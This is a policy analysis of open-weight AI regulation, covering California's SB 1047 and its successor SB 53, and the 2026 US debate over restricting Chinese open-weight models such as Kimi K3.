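Polarisation is the weakest explanation for the gap between NTIA's advice and what followed. Respondents disagreed about restrictions, but most accepted marginal risk as the test, and the largest sellers of closed models did not ask for limits on open ones. Polarisation may still have done the plan some harm later, because few people are committed to defending a plan that neither bans open models nor guarantees that they will stay unrestricted. There is little direct evidence of this.

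The change of government explains more. The new administration revoked the order and ended the compulsory reporting, and its officials saw regulation mainly as an obstacle to American leadership. Yet it did not reverse NTIA's main conclusion, since both administrations left developers free to publish weights and wanted to support open models. Rivalry with China best explains what the new government chose to do instead. R1 gave it a strategic reason to promote American open models and an obvious target for CAISI's tests.

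Money and time probably mattered as well. NTIA had warned that monitoring would need significant investment and expertise across many agencies, but it gave no deadline for setting the thresholds. Biden's administration had less than six months to start the work and left office without adopting any thresholds. Even a government that fully agreed with the report could easily have put off such an expensive task while no open model had yet caused a disaster.

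## California's SB 1047 and the law that replaced it

In 2024 California's legislature tried to decide in advance when a model is dangerous enough for a government to step in, an approach NTIA was about to recommend. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February, two weeks before NTIA published its questions. The bill would have required developers of the largest models, open or closed, to take precautions against catastrophes. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists 12 versions from those months, so two people could disagree about what the bill required and both be right about the version they had read.

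### What the bill required, version by version

The bill dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a model above the bill's threshold, the bill required a developer to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. This last rule mattered most for open weights, because a developer that publishes them cannot take them back if it has misjudged the risk.

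| | 8 April | 5 June | Committee text, 18 June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | Over 10^26 calculations in training, or similar performance | Over 10^26 calculations costing over $100 million | Same, but a state agency could change the number of calculations from 2027 | Same |
| When someone who retrains a copy becomes responsible for it | Never | Above 25% of the original training compute | From 3 × 10^25 calculations | From 3 × 10^25 calculations costing over $10 million |
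| What the developer must be able to shut down | All copies on computers that "a person" controls | Copies held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, except under standard licences | The model, and any copies the developer controls | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
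| False statements to the state | Perjury | Perjury | Perjury | No new criminal liability |

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have been very hard for developers of open-weight models to comply with. Its shutdown requirement could be read to cover copies on other people's computers. Developers would also have needed reasonable safeguards against anyone using a modified copy to cause a critical harm, no matter how heavily someone else had retrained it.

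Wiener then met people from the open-source community, and on 5 June the California Legislature published a narrower text. It added the cost floor and made anyone who heavily retrained a model responsible for the result. It also exempted models from the shutdown duty if people had obtained them under a licence available to anyone, as most open licences are.

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called the requirements "not onerous" but raised a doubt about modified copies. The original developer would answer for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 calculations, nearly a third of the bill's computing threshold. The staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". According to OpenAI, its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put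 at roughly 200,000 tokens. A leaked figure for GPT-4's training was 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A developer that published its weights would therefore have to answer for many altered copies that it could not see or prevent.

The committee's remedy was to let a new state agency adjust the thresholds from 2027. But a lower threshold for fine-tuning would only move the burden from the original developer to smaller companies. It would not help with the worst cases either, since someone who removes a model's safeguards to attack people will not write a safety plan.

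The bill also contained a version of the marginal risk test. The April text counted a capability as dangerous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", meaning a model above the bill's threshold. The committee's staff thought this too generous, because the maker of a robot that stabbed people could argue that anyone can pick up a knife. They replaced it with an exception for harm that resulted from publicly available information. The final text limited that exception to information an ordinary person could reasonably find, and added that the developer's work must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. By August, the bill included much of what Kapoor and colleagues had asked policymakers to consider.

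### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Encode Justice stressed that no public model was yet large enough for the bill to cover. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Wiener argued that lawmakers had too often waited for technology to do harm before acting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, was willing to support the bill if the legislature amended it.

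The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against SB 1047. They objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses and would make developers liable for failing to foresee what other people did. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator campaigned hardest. OpenAI also opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Its opposition counts against the common suspicion that sellers of closed models wanted such laws to keep out open rivals.

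The bill's opponents contradicted each other about whom it would harm. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that start-ups would have to meet the bill's requirements whenever they modified a large open model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that modified models got special treatment, which would entrench the large companies whose models everyone else adapted. The Chamber's account was closer to the bill's text, because a company that made small changes to someone else's model had none of a developer's duties.

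By July the argument had become bitter. Wiener compared it to the gang rivalry in *West Side Story* and told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." Some opponents accused the bill's authors of bad intentions. The newsletter From the New World wrote that the bill would "intentionally destroy" open-source AI, although Wiener had already amended it twice in response to open-source developers.

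### Five claims and the text behind them

The most damaging claim was that developers could go to prison for what users did. A letter organised by Y Combinator, quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". This was false. The June text made it perjury to lie in a safety certificate, but a person commits perjury only by willfully stating something they know to be untrue, not by failing to foresee misuse. Wiener rejected the claim in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter of 1 July.

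Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument. It accepted that perjury requires willfulness, but feared that executives would have to swear to vague judgements about the size of a risk and could be prosecuted for leaving something out. This is a reasonable objection to a criminal penalty. But Wiener complained to Lawfare (2024) that some people at the firm were still telling developers that the bill would send them to prison.

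Another common claim was that every model would need a "kill switch". On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the shutdown duty covered all models above the threshold, "whether in the control of the developer or not". The firm had found a real flaw in the wording, because the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied to modified copies but not to the model itself. But the committee text classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so copies on other people's computers were already outside the duty. The committee's staff had also explained that developers could build the switch into their own hardware and that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". The final text applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" to the model itself as well.

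Andreessen Horowitz also wrongly told Wiener that anyone who modified a large model "in any way" would fall under the law. The bill defined a developer as someone who trained such a model or fine-tuned one with a lot of compute. To show that the fine-tuning threshold was low, the firm listed three existing models above 3 × 10^25 calculations, including Llama 3.1 405B. But it counted all the calculations used to train them, while the bill counted only those used to fine-tune a model already above the main threshold. The firm was right that the fine-tuning rule then had no minimum cost.

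Opponents most often claimed that the bill would stifle or end open-source AI. No version banned the publication of weights, and the committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the compute needed to fall under the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a better argument in a letter of 7 August. Small companies use advanced open models because larger companies publish them, and she expected the larger companies to stop if they became liable for other people's misuse. Her prediction can't be checked against the bill's text, and a cautious company might well have kept its largest models closed, but it concerned a handful of future models, not open-source AI in general. Even Dahlgren, who was writing about defence rather than campaigning, described the bill simply as a proposal to limit the distribution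 of open models.

Supporters exaggerated too, by playing down the bill's effect on open-source AI. The committee's staff told the open-source community it could "rest easy", and *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats, rejected the idea that the bill would slow open-source innovation. These reassurances were accurate for every open model then available but misleading for the models the bill was written for. A company publishing one of those would have had to assess what others could turn it into, and might have had to withhold it.

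### What the August amendments changed

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) made the most specific open-source objections. On 8 August they praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster but asked for major changes. They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is fair about developers' limited control over users but less fair about harm, because the bill concerned models that might greatly increase an attacker's abilities, whereas a word processor barely helps a kidnapper.

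A week later Wiener announced a large set of amendments. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

| What the three organisations wanted | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| A clear meaning for "reasonable assurance" | Replaced it with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law |
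| No duty to name in advance the tests that would prove a model safe | Required developers to record their tests before release, not before training |
| Limits on a new agency's power over the thresholds | Abolished the agency and gave the task to an existing one, under a board with a seat for the open-source community |
| A broader definition of open-source AI | Left the term out of its list of definitions |
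| Less responsibility for what users do | Kept the duty to take care over modified copies, but only for harms the developer had materially enabled |

Leaving out the definition did little harm, because no developer's duties depended on it. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a licence clause can determine whether a developer has to keep documentation.

The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. According to Calvin, the original developer would not have been liable, for example, if an attacker modified a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch.

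One amendment seems to have been badly drafted. The sponsors wanted to exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, but the final text passed by the California Legislature put that figure into the definition of a modified copy. Read literally, the definition covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That would exclude the cheapest and most worrying copies, such as "Spicy", the altered Llama 2 from the 2023 hackathon. A court might have avoided this result, because the bill separately required developers to test for the removal of safeguards.

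Anthropic, which had asked for changes in July, told Newsom after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But Anthropic sells closed models, so its change of mind is weak evidence of whether the amendments satisfied open-source developers. Most prominent opponents still opposed the bill. On 12 September, the National Venture Capital Association's *Request for Veto* (2024) asked Newsom to reject it. *Open Letter*, another appeal for a veto, warned that the bill "would stifle open-source AI development", almost the same words Andreessen Horowitz had used in June.

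Some opponents raised objections that no amendment could have resolved. The House Science Committee Democrats argued in a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly that the standards and tests needed to carry out the bill barely existed. Others relied on the authority of fellow opponents. According to *Lies and deception*, a post hostile to the opponents, Nancy Pelosi justified her opposition partly by citing House colleagues and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the same colleagues. Someone who trusted any of them could have opposed the bill without learning what the latest version required.

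Supporters also claimed to have the public behind them. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) described this as support for "Accountability of Big Tech", which is much broader than the bill. Few people have a settled view on who should answer for a modified copy of a model, so their answers to a pollster depend heavily on how the bill is described. They are more likely to support safety tests for technology giants than fines for start-ups.

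### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power rather than their risk. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He did not mention open source, open weights or modified copies.

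Newsom's first objection conflicted with what open-source developers wanted. They had welcomed high thresholds because these exempted most open models, and a law that covered small but dangerous models would reach many more of them. He had a point about the bill's rigidity, because the state could adjust the compute threshold from 2027 but only the legislature could lower the $100 million floor, even if a cheaper model turned out to be dangerous. His second objection fits the opponents' case better, because a law about uses would shift some of the burden from the companies that publish a model to those that deploy it.

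The campaign over open source may still have influenced Newsom. It helped persuade prominent Democrats to oppose the bill, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that the state depends on. But nothing in his veto message shows that he vetoed the bill to protect open weights. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only law "may well be warranted". The same day, he announced that leading AI experts would advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

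### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Wiener's office said in a press release that the bill would turn voluntary safety commitments by companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI into law. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 calculations, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days instead of the 72 hours in SB 1047.

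SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown duty, annual outside audits and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Published weights get no exemption, because making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. A large company that publishes weights must therefore disclose much the same things as one that sells access. SB 53 doesn't forbid the company to publish a model if its own tests look alarming, and doesn't hold the company responsible for what other people later do to the model.

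After the veto, Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, predicted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* that other states would copy the bill or do something similar. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, and it restores the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 brings back annual independent audits for large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The revenue thresholds in California and New York exempt universities and volunteer groups that publish weights, but they also exempt small companies with powerful open models, a gap Newsom had criticised in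 SB 1047.

The fight over SB 1047 improved the bill but ended with a weaker law in its place. Objections from open-source advocates removed the perjury clause, the unworkable shutdown duty and the unlimited responsibility for other people's retraining. The veto caused less delay than it might seem, because SB 1047's main penalties would have applied only to harm from January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect. But California lost the power to stop a dangerous release, which SB 1047 would have given it. Disclosure may be a tolerable substitute for that power when a model is hosted, but it is a poor one when the weights are published, because nobody can recall them.

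## The proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models in 2026

In July 2026, a Chinese laboratory announced an open-weight model nearly as good as the best closed ones, and Axios reported that officials in Washington might ban such models. The debate then moved from what developers may publish, the issue in the fight over SB 1047, to what American companies may download. By early December there was no general ban, and hardly anyone had publicly defended one. Anthropic, the company most often accused of wanting a ban, had rejected the idea in writing.

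### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) reports that in mid-July the Artificial Analysis index, which ranks models by their test results, placed K3 fourth in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Moonshot itself said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". It published the weights on 27 July, as promised.

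Few people can run K3 themselves. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A company with its own servers can manage that, but most other users would have to rent access from a firm that hosts the model or use a smaller model.

On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Its anonymous sources described several earlier attempts to discourage their use:

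- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered issuing a warning about Chinese laboratories.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
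- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four measures. Some of those officials had since left the government, and colleagues who favoured a harder line had become more influential. None of the measures was an outright ban, though any of them might have persuaded a cautious company to stop using Chinese models. One source expected the government to rely on procurement rules, threats and public pressure, an approach the source called "slower and more durable".

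That week officials also accused Moonshot of copying American models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, claimed that the company had built a platform for large-scale distillation, that is, for training its own models on the outputs of American ones. The administration said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable. Kratsios had made a similar charge against foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, in an April memo (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table".

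Kratsios also wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) concluded that the administration was defending open models while accusing particular companies of theft. It appeared on 24 July, the day the technology industry published its letter against restrictions.

The Entity List is poorly suited to stopping Americans from using a published model. It requires a licence to export American technology to a listed company, but someone who downloads a model exports nothing to its developer. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is on the list and its models remain popular in the United States, although Axios' sources thought a listing would effectively cut off American access. A listing would have more effect on companies that need a contract with the developer. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate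 a separate agreement, and their lawyers might well advise against signing one with a listed company.

The government had far more control over closed American models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

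### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The letter Nvidia published on 24 July began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 names by the following Tuesday, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 by 2 August. A day later, the copy on Microsoft's website listed more than 270, by then including Amazon. Anthropic was the only leading American developer of closed models that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

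Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a reply on 27 July. The table sets it beside the letter.

| Subject | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of open weights | Wider access, more competition, more control for customers | Mostly agrees, and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" |
| Loss of control | Developers cannot control released weights, and altered copies are hard to trace | Safeguards and monitoring are very hard to apply, and nobody can withdraw the weights |
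| A ban on open weights | The wrong response | The wrong response, and one Anthropic "has never advocated" |
| Copying of closed models | Targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction | Agrees, and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation |
| Attackers and defenders | Open models strengthen defence and help people develop safeguards | The opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology |
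| What governments should do | Provide computing power and shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions | Keep advanced chips from China, deter large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models |

Amodei and the signatories agreed about the ban that had started the argument, but they disagreed, mainly about what should happen before a very capable model is released. Amodei wanted compulsory tests to show whether openness made the model more dangerous. The signatories also praised testing, but they meant the tests that outsiders can run once they have the weights. They opposed "premature restrictions" without explaining whether a compulsory test would be one.

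The signatories also never mentioned China, Moonshot or Kimi K3. Officials were considering action against Chinese models, and the signatories responded by defending open weights in general. This made it easy for very different companies to sign, but it left the specific charges unanswered. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* says they rejected the claim that Kimi was based on stolen material, but they took no position on it. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that the campaign "overshot its mark", because even if a ban is a bad idea, it does not follow that open models should escape rules meant to reduce risk.

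Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. He argued that the reported ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would not prevent this, because such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. He argued that the ban would not stop cyberattacks or biological attacks either, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry them out.

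This argument is persuasive about deliberate misuse but leaves out accidents. Amodei's own list of dangers includes alignment problems, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. A law-abiding company could unknowingly deploy such a model. A ban on business use would reduce that risk, but it would have serious drawbacks.

His alternative is also difficult, because American law cannot easily make Moonshot submit a model for testing. Amodei acknowledged that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought it might, because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Some testing is possible without the Chinese government's help. On 23 July, before the weights were public, the American and British governments' testing institutes published a joint evaluation that found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other leading models.

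### How each side described the other

The dispute over motives began before either text appeared. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that every three to five months these laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said he had taken no part in any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models. The source's account and Brockman's could both be true, because the source did not name a company and also mentioned allies.

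When the letter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the three biggest companies that had not signed it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. Two of the three signed within days. Their initial absence was weak evidence that they wanted a ban, and their later signatures are little evidence of what they had told officials in private. Critics then accused Anthropic of favouring a ban to protect its business, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Amodei granted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his goal.

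Some of the harshest criticism of open models came from Dean Ball, who had once championed them. He had counted the comments supporting openness in NTIA's 2024 consultation and later helped write the AI Action Plan, and by then was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes his claims that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", because they discourage investment in the most advanced models, and that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

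Yet Ball also doubted that copying could explain how good K3 was, a view that did not help OpenAI's case against Chinese rivals. People freely attacked each other's motives that July, but which side they were on did not always determine how they read the evidence.

### Four questions that people argued about as one

Calls for a "ban" reflected four separate worries. Each needs a different remedy, and barring American businesses from using Chinese models would address only one of them reasonably well.

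| Worry | Remedy that fits | What a ban on business use would do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will use the model to cause serious harm | Test all very capable models, wherever they come from, and strengthen defences | Little, because criminals would ignore it |
| The country will come to depend on a foreign supplier | Build good alternatives, record which models are in use, and keep foreign ones out of sensitive systems | Reduce dependence, but leave many companies without an equally good and cheap substitute |
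| A developer copied a closed model | Punish companies shown to have done it, and make copying harder | Punish honest Chinese developers along with guilty ones |
| Cheap Chinese models will drive out American ones | Give American developers of open models computing power and customers | Protect American companies, but raise prices |

A model's nationality has almost no bearing on what a criminal can do with it. The lag between closed and open models matters more. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, depending on the measure. Tests of the best closed models can therefore still give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, as NTIA had hoped in 2024. But the White House's voluntary framework for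 cooperating with AI developers left open models out, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026). A lobbyist quoted there thought it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's family of models. That is true of Chinese developers, who are unlikely to volunteer, but it doesn't explain why the framework should leave out American open models too.

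Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, makes the fullest case for worrying about dependence on Chinese models. She compares them with the network equipment that Huawei sold cheaply worldwide with the help of Chinese state credit. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and the approved costs later reached $4.98 billion. American officials had feared espionage, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a Chinese agency spied through a Huawei back door. Sharma argues that China's power came from its customers' dependence on the equipment.

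The comparison with Huawei is weaker for the weights. Huawei's customers needed its equipment to keep working, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can keep it for ever. German, Italian and Australian authorities have acted against DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, but Ferrari points out that a model on the user's own machines sends no data elsewhere. Sharma accepts that a downloaded file gives its owner real control, but she worries about the next version, which the owner doesn't have, and about the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that accumulate around one family of models. For now she considers this dependence shallow, because a ministry could switch to an American model within months.

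A ban would prevent the dependence from deepening in the United States, but not in the countries where Sharma expects most of the contest to take place. She recommends that Washington offer those countries good open models, along with affordable computing power and financing.

**Alleged copying.** People often merged the question of whether Moonshot copied Fable with the question of how much copying contributed to K3. Officials asserted that Moonshot had copied Fable. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agreed with Ball that people exaggerate the effect of distillation, and thought it was becoming less important as training methods changed. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American leaders but not past them. A company that broke the rules could still have done most of the work itself. It might then deserve a penalty, but the penalty would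 not restore much of America's lead.

If Moonshot copied Fable, it would have wronged Anthropic just as much by keeping K3 closed, so the remedy should target whoever did the copying. In April Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill that would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Companies can also protect themselves. In October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude and stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, because altering it can expose the model's intermediate reasoning. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes this as part of a wider shift towards technical defences.

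Ferrari takes almost the opposite approach and wants Congress to stop companies from forbidding distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), at least between American firms. American laboratories forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. American makers of open models obey, while Chinese ones face little enforcement. As a result, Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in training its own open-weight model, Inkling. The change would give open developers better models to learn from, but the laboratories that paid for those models would have less reason to build the next ones. Congress could combine such a rule with sanctions on foreign companies that use fake accounts, but it would then be punishing foreign companies partly for a practice it had made legal between American ones.

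**Market competition.** Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban with the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States and have raised prices there. A ban would also invite retaliation. The comparison supports letting customers buy cheaper models, but it doesn't address the complaint that state support lets Chinese developers charge low prices. Even so, a ban would leave American customers with few good open models. Inkling, with 975 billion weights, was the strongest Western open model in July, but it trailed the leading Chinese models.

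CEPA suggests that the United States should press its advantage in chip manufacturing, because Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can. That would slow Chinese developers of both closed and open models. It may also encourage openness. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that China publishes models partly so that developers around the world can improve them, which helps make up for its shortage of hardware.

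### What Washington did instead

| Measure | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General ban on Chinese open-weight models | Not adopted |
| Entity List designations over distillation | Threatened in July, none by mid-October |
| Removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | Ordered by Congress in December 2025 |
| H.R. 10670, and section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposed limits on government procurement |
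| Sanctions for copying American models | Proposed in the House in April |
| Promotion of American open models and publicity about the risks of Chinese ones | Bill moving through Congress in September |
| Public disclosure by American companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in the administration in November |
| House committees' 12 recommendations | Published on 20 November, not binding |

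Congress has so far limited only what public bodies buy and use. Sharma thinks this is partly for legal reasons, because a ban on downloading may be unlawful, whereas the government can choose its own suppliers. Lawmakers had proposed a wider limit in 2025, in a bipartisan bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* mentions exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Procurement limits address the worry about dependence on Chinese models in sensitive systems, but do little about misuse or copying.

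The September bill in Congress would instead promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from November, says the administration also considered requiring companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service agent. Officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Such a notice would show customers where a model comes from but not whether it is safe, and it could embarrass a company that has tested a Chinese model carefully and runs it on its own machines.

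Two days later, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their staff had questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner, the Select Committee on China, reached five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to trace.
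- They choose these models for their price, flexibility and performance, and no American open model competes on both price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
- China publishes weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, with state support, and has begun to charge for some uses.
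- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of their weaknesses.

The chairmen's recommendations don't include a general ban, but their language was stronger than those recommendations required. The title of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) claims that China wants to get American companies "addicted" to its models, and the foreword accuses Beijing of using "stolen intelligence". Yet in July, in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen had acknowledged that companies had ordinary reasons for using Chinese models, such as lower costs and greater customisation.

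The committees would bar Chinese models only from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want systematic tests of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. This list would be more useful than a website notice, because a developer can adapt and rename a model several times before it reaches a customer. The chairmen also asked the administration to give American developers of open models federal computing resources and to have government agencies use the developers' products (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

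The recommendations separate the four worries better than the public debate did, with different measures for dependence, security, copying and competition. The weakest part is the finding that copying explains much of China's progress. Ball and Lambert had already given reasons to doubt this, although the committees received classified briefings and may know more than they published.

It is unclear how much the July campaign had to do with the lack of a ban. Officials had rejected similar ideas before any letter was written, and American companies had few good substitutes for Chinese models. Diplomacy mattered too. The chairmen published their findings hours after Trump returned from a friendly meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Industry did not consider the matter closed. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access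 to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### How China weighs openness and control

Chinese officials face a similar choice, because they have to decide which models Chinese companies may give away. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that open-source AI was a "historic opportunity". He presented China as a provider of AI for the public good and promised help to developing countries. Alibaba had kept its largest models closed since late 2025, but within days of the speech it said it would publish the weights of a new one, Qwen3.8-Max.

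There are practical reasons for this policy besides goodwill. Zixuan Li of Z.ai said in 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models", which suggests that it might not always be necessary. Open models can also create demand for Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek published a model in a data format designed for the next generation of those chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day of its release in spring 2026.

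Some Chinese officials were already considering limits when Xi spoke. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Reuters had reported nine days earlier that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by forbidding their public release. Uren expects the growing hacking ability of open models to worry Beijing. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, the state already controls the domestic internet so closely that fear of dissidents using open models against the Communist Party, another common explanation, is unlikely to be the motive.

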